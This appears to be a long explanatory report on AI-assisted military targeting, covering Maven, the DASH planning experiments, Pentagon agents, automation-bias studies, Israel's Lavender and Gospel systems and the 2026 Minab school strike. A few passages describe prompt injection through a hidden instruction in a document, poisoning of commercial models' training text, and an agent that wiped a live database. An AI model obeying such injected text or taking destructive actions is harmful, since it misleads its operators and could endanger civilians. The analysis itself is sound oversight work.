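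The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Using a single system removes conflicting target lists as a source of error. Staff who plan air strikes have long kept these lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that if officers move a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. But if the single system contains a mistake, everyone sees the same mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect some staff to stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has already done it.

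The two researchers would like similar software to handle the daily air tasking order, which assigns every aircraft its missions. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before flights begin, because one late change can force them to move dozens of aircraft, crews and tankers. One of the researchers saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, the American commander, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Delivery companies such as FedEx already use algorithms to reschedule thousands of packages, and the researchers think assigning aircraft to targets is a similar problem. They are much less hopeful about software choosing the right weapon for each target, which they think still takes an experienced person. The US Air Force tested AI on that task in 2025.

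### The DASH experiments

The Air Force claimed that in the first round of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes DASH-2, which took place in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched battle-management crews at work and built tools to help the crews match an aircraft and a weapon to an identified target. Crews without the tools then competed against crews with them.

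The crews working alone produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. That made the AI 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who helped lead the project, described one that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud, where its seeker might not detect it. He didn't say how many plans had such faults. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude thought more time would let them add the missing checks.

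An error of this kind is hard to catch because the aircraft, weapon and target may all look right. Checking also takes time. If an experienced officer needs two minutes per plan, checking ten plans takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the crews needed to write three of their own. The officer could ask for fewer plans or have other software check them against the weather forecast first. Otherwise, the time spent on review cancels most of the 400-fold gain.

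DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account. People took about 19 minutes to develop courses of action, and 48 percent of these were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard. The organizers checked the output for invented facts and found none.

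Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems. Most of the crews came from air operations, but they had an hour to handle tasks such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electronic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for real weapons data, so the crews could not use the figures they knew.

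Before the test, the crews and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and tables. Unlike the software, the crews forgot parts of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could read them. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

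This comparison sets the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for the crews as a whole. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organizers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. This made DASH-3 a weak test of whether developers had fixed the weather failures of DASH-2's tools.

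Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. That fits the Air Force's view that none of the tools was ready for operations. In the Air Force's planning model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that crews can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting this one to a single minute would shorten the whole process from 247 minutes to 229, a saving of 7 percent.

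Measurements that cover more of the work show smaller gains. Thunderforge, a Pentagon program that gives AI agents to planners at the Pacific and European commands, reportedly helped teams finish their mission analysis 36 percent faster with equal or better quality. Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) attributes the figure to an unnamed research organization. The figure deserves some suspicion because it appeared alongside promotion for an e-book by Scale AI, which sells such software. But a gain of that size is at least believable for a process that people still have to think through.

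The DASH results are good evidence that software can produce usable plans quickly from a short, clean briefing. They are much weaker evidence about target selection, because the DASH-2 scenario supplied the targets. A plan to bomb a school could have passed every check if the scenario had listed the school as a missile store.

### From chatbots to agents

Most Pentagon staff encounter generative AI as a chatbot for office work. In December 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. The portal offered Google's Gemini at first and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department also planned to add Claude until its dispute with Anthropic. The portal is for sensitive but unclassified material, and staff use it for tasks such as filling out travel forms.

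Mazol said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. At the start of 2025, about 80,000 had been using any generative AI. Harper (2026) reported these figures in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher number that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's. By either count, more than half of the workforce has used GenAI.mil. Mazol also said that the department would put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them much closer to operations.

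By April 2026, staff had used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 agents. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a cycle. The model writes an instruction for a tool, such as a database search or a mapping program. Other software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then chooses its next step. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. An agent looking for launchers might search the night's radar images, compare each candidate with old reports, request another satellite pass over the two best sites and draft a strike option for one of them.

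Small errors add up in such a chain. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 20 steps without an error about 67 percent of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so this figure is pessimistic. But if the third step produces a wrong location that looks plausible, the agent may base the remaining 17 steps on it, and the officer who receives the finished option and its map may not notice the error.

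The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DOW), announced a project called Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials state that the system will not select or strike targets by itself. Still, agents that search without being asked influence what a commander considers. A commander can reject a bad option but cannot easily notice a better one that the agents left out.

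The agents are also hard to supervise. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, mentioned a business whose agent wiped a live database. Some developers have responded with narrower products. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes WarClaw, an agent tool that former military operators trained on actual military tasks. A smaller model gives users more control, but a narrow agent can still work from a bad report.

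At least one agency has planned to take people out of producing intelligence, a step that comes before a strike is approved. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. He was describing a plan, which may not have been carried out. If it was, a commander who approves a strike might be the first person to look at the evidence for it.

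### How these models fail

A generative model produces text by repeatedly selecting a likely next fragment. It does this whether or not the answer is in the prompt, so an invented grid reference can look exactly like a copied one. Such inventions are called hallucinations, and someone has to find any that appear in a target file before the strike.

Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that some hallucinations are unavoidable because a model performs a limited amount of computation for each fragment it writes and cannot reliably do tasks that require more. Defense One cites this as a reason to doubt that agents can do what the Pentagon expects. The argument applies to a model that has to answer within a fixed number of steps. An agent can take more steps or hand the calculation to other software, so the limit is less of a problem for the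 systems the Pentagon is buying now. Many of the errors that matter in targeting do not involve difficult computation. For example, a model can miscopy a date from a report, or copy it correctly from a report that is ten years old.

Old data is a problem for any decision-support system. A building may have been a barracks when an analyst wrote the report and a clinic by the time the model reads it, so even an accurate summary of the report could lead to a strike on a clinic. Retrieval makes this more likely if the software ranks passages only by how well they match the question, since a detailed old report may match better than a short recent correction. Developers can attach dates and favor newer passages, but this only helps if someone has written the correction. A commentary in Defense One (2026) argues that in the Iran war Central Command apparently failed to validate target data from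 another agency, because targets were arriving faster than staff could verify them.

An enemy can also plant false data. Systems like Maven can take in social media posts and commercial data as well as military reports, so an opponent could post fake photographs of launchers at an empty farm. Language models add a new method of deception. They receive instructions and data as text in the same prompt, so a document can contain a hidden instruction to ignore a certain site, which some models will follow. A chatbot would then produce a bad summary, while an agent with access to other systems could act on the instruction, for example by canceling a satellite pass.

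The wording of a question also affects the answer. An officer who asks "Which of these sites are probably launchers?" invites a list, while asking "Is there enough evidence that any of these sites is a launcher?" allows for the answer no. Two officers with the same reports could therefore receive different targets without knowing why. A headquarters can ask the same question in several ways and treat any disagreement between the answers as a warning. The U.S. Army is trying another approach with COA-GPT, a planning testbed in which leaders can draw on a shared map to direct the AI. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle. An arrow on a map is less ambiguous than a written instruction to go around the north side, though it cannot express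 everything a commander wants.

Asking the model to explain its ranking is of limited use, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what led to the ranking. If a model ranks a farm first and cites a report of truck traffic, the traffic may be real but irrelevant to how the model produced the list. An analyst can check whether the report exists and mentions trucks, but has no comparable way to check whether the trucks affected the ranking. Confidence scores do not solve this problem either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence, and that operators generally lack tools to detect automatically when an AI output is likely to be wrong.

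Outsiders know little about how often Maven is wrong, partly because the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, Maven's vision models reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather in 2024 and about 30 percent in snow. Bloomberg reported that year that people in the XVIII Airborne Corps identified them correctly 84 percent of the time.

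Those models have probably improved since, and repeated looks can also raise the chance of detection. If misses are independent, a system that finds a tank 60 percent of the time should find it at least once in three looks about 94 percent of the time. For a system that finds it 30 percent of the time, the figure is 66 percent. A language model could therefore help by comparing detections over several days. But misses are rarely independent, because the same snow or camouflage net spoils every look. Repetition also multiplies false alarms, so the model needs some way to discard a tractor that the vision software has labeled a tank three times.

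### Can verified data fix this?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, opposes using these models in targeting. Khlaaf considers them too inaccurate for work in which a mistake kills people. Khlaaf also rejects human review as a remedy, telling MIT Technology Review in 2025 that if a model draws on thousands of data points, a person can't realistically sift through them to check whether the conclusion is wrong.

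In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker also argue that commercial models give enemies more ways to attack the military systems that use them. Developers train these models on vast amounts of public text, and an opponent can add to that text long before an army buys the model. The paper concludes that armed forces may have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models. The Pentagon has instead adopted commercial models, including those on GenAI.mil and Claude in Maven.

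The usual reply is that developers can ground a model in verified data by instructing it to answer only from a defined set of documents that people have checked. Breaking Defense calls this a well-attested way to reduce hallucinations, and the absence of hallucinations in DASH-3 supports that claim. Grounding also helps with review, because if every sentence in a summary cites a passage, an analyst can check ten passages instead of thousands of reports. This answers part of Khlaaf's objection, though the analyst still won't see what the search left out.

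The reply works better for some tasks than for others. In planning, staff can often verify the data in advance. Their own side controls facts such as a missile's range and the number of tankers at a base, and these would fit in a briefing like the 20 pages in DASH-3. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also favor narrow jobs for language models, such as preparing versions of an order that staff can release to allies. An invented callsign in an order is a serious mistake, but ordinary software can catch it by checking the order against the list of callsigns.

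Identifying targets depends on facts about an enemy who hides them and lies about them, and no one has a verified list to check the model's answer against. Grounding the model in intelligence reports can ensure that its summary matches them, but it can't establish that the reports are true or recent. If analysts had to verify every report before the model used it, they would be doing most of the reading that the model was supposed to save them.

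## When human approval is not control

When nobody can verify a model's sources in advance, the person who approves the strike is the main safeguard left. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) objects that calling this person "in the loop" sets "no qualitative threshold" for what they contribute.

### What approval requires

An approval step matters only if the approver would stop some of the strikes that should not happen. To do that, the approver needs time, independent information, competence, freedom to refuse, and a record that lets others check the decision. If any of these is missing, oversight is incomplete and the approval may be nominal. The remedy depends on what is missing. For example, giving an officer more time does not help if their superiors won't accept a refusal.

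A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, imagines an officer who has too little time to check a targeting recommendation. At 2:47 a.m. the officer receives a recommended target from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied analysts the officer has never met spent sixteen hours studying activity at the target. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give advice. That is enough time to ask a question or two, but not to review any meaningful part of the analysts' sixteen hours of work.

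Having hours to review a recommendation helps little if everything on the screen comes from the system that made it. Patriot crews had this problem in 2003 when they treated a second battery's report as confirmation, although similar equipment had produced it. Independent information could be drone video or a human source that the software did not use to make its recommendation.

A competent reviewer knows the subject as well as the software. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that Hamas members often used *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and that Israeli software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. A reviewer who sees only a translation has little chance of noticing such a mistake. Meanwhile, Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, was cutting Arabic specialists and hiring engineers.

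Pressure from superiors can take away officers' freedom to refuse, even without a formal order. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for a report in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, preserved in AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). One officer recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." The article on The Cove ends with a reminder that officers can say no, but that is unlikely to be enough if their superiors judge them by how many targets they produce.

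Without a record, nobody can find out whether the other conditions were met. According to the Post's investigation, senior Israeli commanders received daily intelligence reports that did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. So they couldn't see whether the algorithm's findings were wrong more often than the analysts'. Records of rejected targets matter too. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the training of one Israeli targeting system was biased because the military had not kept data on the targets analysts rejected. That data would also have shown how often analysts rejected targets.

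The Cove's article proposes that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence score and the origin of its data before the commander approves a strike. A second officer would have to agree to any strike whose risk to civilians exceeds a set level. These steps would improve the record and might improve the decision, but they would use up some of the 90 seconds.

### The arithmetic of review

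Suppose a headquarters has to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace reported from the Iran campaign covered in the next section. If a single officer makes every decision, each target can get at most about 86 seconds on average.

A headquarters can review more targets at once by adding reviewers. At 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets take 500 team-hours, so finishing in 24 hours requires about 21 teams working at all times. With eight-hour shifts and three people per team, that means 63 teams, or 189 people. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who reportedly said that human review of every AI-generated target was not feasible. Such a review would need far more people than the Maven cell, which had about 20, but less than a tenth of the 2,000 or more behind the targeting cell of 2003. A military could assign some of the labor that software saves to checking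 the software's work.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, or 50 out of 1,000. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors let 10 bad strikes through, and reviewers who catch 40 percent let 30 through. If two reviewers each catch 40 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, 18 bad strikes still get through, more than with one reviewer who catches 80 percent. If the two look at the same summary, their mistakes will be related and more than 18 will get through.

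Reviewers also reject good targets. If they turn down 10 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, the commander loses 95 valid strikes to stop 40 bad ones. A commander in the middle of a war will notice the 95 lost strikes sooner, particularly if nobody investigates the strikes afterwards, and this creates pressure to approve.

A team that approves every target will be right 95 percent of the time, so reviewers' own experience does little to correct the habit. At 30 minutes per target, a team sees 16 targets in a shift, and on average fewer than one is wrong.

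### What the experiments show

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

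After participants answered, most received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who had done well in practice also changed their answers less often.

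Half of the advice was right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background improved their answers in about half of the changes they made, no better than chance, while those with the most did so in nearly 70 percent. Knowing about AI seems to have helped them judge when to follow the advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds counted, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right.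 When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate, after adjustment, that cadets switched in 8.3 percent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 percent.

The cadets also distinguished better between advisers, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Civilians hardly reacted to that description. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

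The civilians may also have relied more on the AI's advice because they were less skilled at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, which is close to chance with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The result is encouraging about these cadets, but it doesn't establish that military training keeps tired officers in a real headquarters from relying too much on AI.

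People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds counted, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. According to the paper, the count covers cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change were counted as rejecting correct advice.

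The larger survey gives a better idea of how often people stick with their own answer against advice. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was randomly right or wrong, it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. If they switched only when it did, they kept their own answer in a little over half of those cases.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a real example of too little trust in automation. They write that the Aegis system correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Aegis could not make that identification, but the crew would still have done better to believe what their screens showed.

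A more reliable system can make its reviewers less careful. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut the wrong recommendations in the earlier example from 50 to 20, but reviewers relax and catch 40 percent of them instead of 80 percent. Twelve bad strikes would then get through, up from 10. Planting false targets, the test suggested earlier for exercises, might also keep reviewers alert in a real campaign, as long as someone reliably removes the false targets before the orders go out.

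None of these experiments tested how officers respond to a language model. The advisers gave a verdict on a single aircraft, while a language model can add a page of well-written reasons. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best remedies push people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This suggests that a fluent justification could also increase misplaced trust, but an experiment with officers and real target files would be much better evidence.

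### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed reports of officers approving machine-suggested targets in wartime concern two systems that Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender suggests people. Neither is known to be a generative model, but in both cases an officer accepts or rejects the machine's suggestion.

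Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabeled learning. Developers give the software data on people they already consider militants and on a much larger, unlabeled population. The software finds characteristics that the first group shares and scores everyone else on how closely they match. Officers then set the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

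Sharing a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses can raise a person's suspicion score. Civilians also change phones and addresses frequently in a war that has driven most people from their homes. Human Rights Watch objects that the score starts from a person's resemblance to a militant, while the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of its selections and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, identified as B., claimed to have "zero added value as a human" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to check that the person was a man. B. did "dozens" of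 these checks a day.

The sex check could reveal that the software had confused a militant with his wife, but not that it had confused him with his brother or marked a civilian man as a militant. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no militant affiliation. The true number may have been higher, because officers reportedly lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the sample did not measure accuracy at the lower threshold.

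B.'s figures also cast doubt on lack of time as the reason for the short checks. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. B. may have had many other duties, but an officer with 20 minutes for this work could probably have found an hour. By this account, the checks were short mainly because the army had stopped requiring longer ones.

The Israeli military rejects the account. In an explanation it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that these tools select targets autonomously or that their use violates international law. It says analysts must examine the basis of each suggestion, and that the analysts who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them.

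| | Officers who spoke to Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that scores nearly everyone in Gaza and marks people for attack | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| The analyst's check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is male | An independent examination of the intelligence |
| Who approves | An officer who acts as a "rubber stamp", after a check on expected civilian deaths | An authorized intelligence officer, then an operational commander |
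| Harm to civilians | Up to 15 or 20 deaths allowed for each junior militant | An individual assessment for every strike |

The IDF and the officers may disagree partly because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. But some of their claims contradict each other. In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it did not use AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, yet in a 2023 lecture the head of Unit 8200's AI center had described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. The same officer also said that people make the final decisions, which supports the IDF on that point. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

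Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that what mattered was the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. They cite the Washington Post investigation, which only partly supports them. In the version in the NZ Herald, vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But it also reports that the military reduced the number of human sources required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and at times the only confirmation needed was that the target was male.

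Both investigations rely heavily on anonymous sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week, so the 20-second figure may be accurate for B. but not for others. The military has not published how long each review took or how many suggestions analysts rejected, which would settle much of the uncertainty.

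### Who answers for the strike

Suppose an officer approves a recommendation that nobody can explain, and the bomb kills a family with no connection to any armed group. One view is that the officer cannot fairly be blamed, because people are responsible for what they could have known and prevented, and an officer who sees only a name and a score could not have discovered the mistake. The developers can say that they never chose the target. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning that someone has done serious harm but nobody can justly be blamed. Human Rights Watch adds that such systems lack the documentation needed to divide responsibility among the people involved.

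Kahn takes the opposite view. Militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground or a plane crashes, and Kahn expects them to write similar rules for autonomous systems. Responsibility doesn't always require direct control. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the Navy instructs the pilot to keep both hands off the stick because the computer handles the launch better, but the pilot remains responsible. Commanders have also long acted on tips from informants whose names they never learn.

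Both comparisons depend on a track record. Everyone on deck can see whether the jet flew, so the Navy knows how well the computer performs. An informant's handler can ask questions and remember whether the last tip was good. A targeting system gets much less feedback, because a man killed by mistake may remain in the files as a militant. If commanders know how often the system has been wrong in similar conditions, and are free to ask for more evidence, it seems fair to hold them responsible for relying on it. Without that knowledge and freedom, they are in much the same position as the officer with the score.

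Someone is still responsible in that case, because someone decided how the officer would work. If Abraham's sources are right, the army measured an error rate of one in ten, approved the system anyway and let officers lower the threshold when targets ran short. The senior people who made those decisions could estimate the number of wrongful deaths better than an officer with 20 seconds could, so most of the blame belongs with them, even though they never looked at an individual target. Proving this would be hard, because investigators would need to know who set the threshold and the checks on a given day, and what the error figures were at the time.

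Some lawyers would still want the approving commander to be liable, because the threat of punishment gives commanders a reason to demand better evidence. The Cove's article bases its proposals on the existing law of command responsibility, in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. But the threat of punishment can influence decisions only if the commander has the power to refuse a target or slow down the process. Without that power, liability determines who is punished but doesn't lead to better evidence.

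### Are people any better?

Defenders of these systems can reply that people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI, as the Vincennes crew did, and that militaries often review those mistakes poorly too. B. told Abraham that a statistical system was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The experiments also offer some support, since cadets changed their answers almost as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's. So replacing the software with a human analyst would not, by itself, make the approving officer more skeptical.

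The reply would be stronger with error rates for people and software on the same targets. The few available figures do not show that the software is more accurate. People in the XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly identified tanks more accurately than Maven's vision models in 2024. According to the Post, an internal Israeli audit found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but gave no figures.

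Even if software is as accurate as human analysts, or more accurate, it can lead to more wrongful strikes if it produces far more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. Suppose the analysts were wrong 20 percent of the time and the software only 5 percent. The analysts would make 10 mistakes a year, and the software would make 10 in two days. A larger war may call for more targets, so this doesn't show that the military should have kept to 50 a year.

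A hundred analysts will misjudge different people for different reasons, while a model that treats frequent changes of address as suspicious will make the same mistake about every displaced family in its data. A repeated error is easier to find and fix than a hundred separate ones, but only if someone investigates enough strikes to notice the pattern.

If militaries review human targeting badly, they have no baseline for claiming that AI has improved it. They could create one by putting targets from analysts and software in a single queue and hiding each target's origin from reviewers. A separate team would then investigate a random sample of strikes and rejections. Senior commanders already could not see a target's origin in the Israeli reports, but the military has not published any comparison of the results.

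## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

Israel's military has published no such comparison, so the main test of AI-assisted targeting at high speed is the American campaign against Iran. The United States and Israel began bombing on February 28, 2026, in what the American military calls Operation Epic Fury. According to The Decoder, earlier press reports described the campaign as the first war in which American forces used AI at scale to select targets. On the first morning, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

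### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). By March 11 they had hit 5,500, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). That is about 400 a day after the first day. Israel counted another 3,400 targets. Preparation explains part of the fast start, since the Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war.

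Commanders have described the role of AI only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on March 11 that AI tools helped staff sift data and could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference a day later that in Iran, Maven had done the jobs described earlier, including combining sensor data, matching units with targets and generating courses of action.

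Press reports go further than these official statements. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two people familiar with its use said that pairing Maven with Anthropic's Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day.

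"Suggested" could mean that the model found sites nobody had listed, or that it moved up entries on a list people wrote years ago. A former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had developed targets for a war with Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the school had not already been on a list. If it was, the software may have influenced whether or when the school was hit without causing the mistake about what the building was. Nobody has published how many of the thousand suggestions were of each kind.

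Anthropic seems to know little about this either. When it sued the Trump administration over their contract dispute, its lawyers cited media reports as evidence that the military had used its tools in the attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). That is plausible for a supplier whose model runs on classified networks, but it also means Anthropic can't rule out a role for Claude at Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The best evidence would be Maven's logs from the days before the strike, which are not public.

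### From the target record to the strike

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of the sequence of events is based on accounts from unnamed officials, who spoke mainly to the Post, The New York Times (2026) and CNN. CNN's reporting on the warnings and the inquiry is in Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| When | What happened | Status |
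|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Walls and new entrances separate the school from a Revolutionary Guard naval base | Visible in satellite images |
| 2019 | An American analyst questions the record for the site | Press reports, repeated by a senator |
| Before the strike | Senior commanders bypass warnings that target records are out of date | Reported by CNN; not officially confirmed |
| February 28 | At least two missiles hit the school | Number of missiles disputed |
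| March 9 | President Trump suggests that Iran may have done it | Official statement, disputed |
| March 11 | Investigators preliminarily find the United States responsible | Reported by the New York Times |
| April | An officer from outside Central Command submits the investigation's findings | Reported by CNN |

The error in the record was about ten years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with an office responsible for keeping its entry current. For the school, that office was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person who knows the process. A former official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that an entry may not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike.

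Years before the strike, at least one intelligence analyst noted changes at the site. The military missed the note, and its systems did not exchange data with each other, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry. Senator Tim Kaine, who dates the analyst's concerns to 2019, complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a target, and asked what formal procedure analysts have for raising such concerns (Kaine, 2026). By 2017, an outdoor play area at the site was visible on Google Earth.

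Accounts differ on what staff thought the building was. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data while planning strikes on the naval base. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby. If someone did label the school a factory, the inquiry would have to explain that mistake as well as the failure to notice a new wall and update old data.

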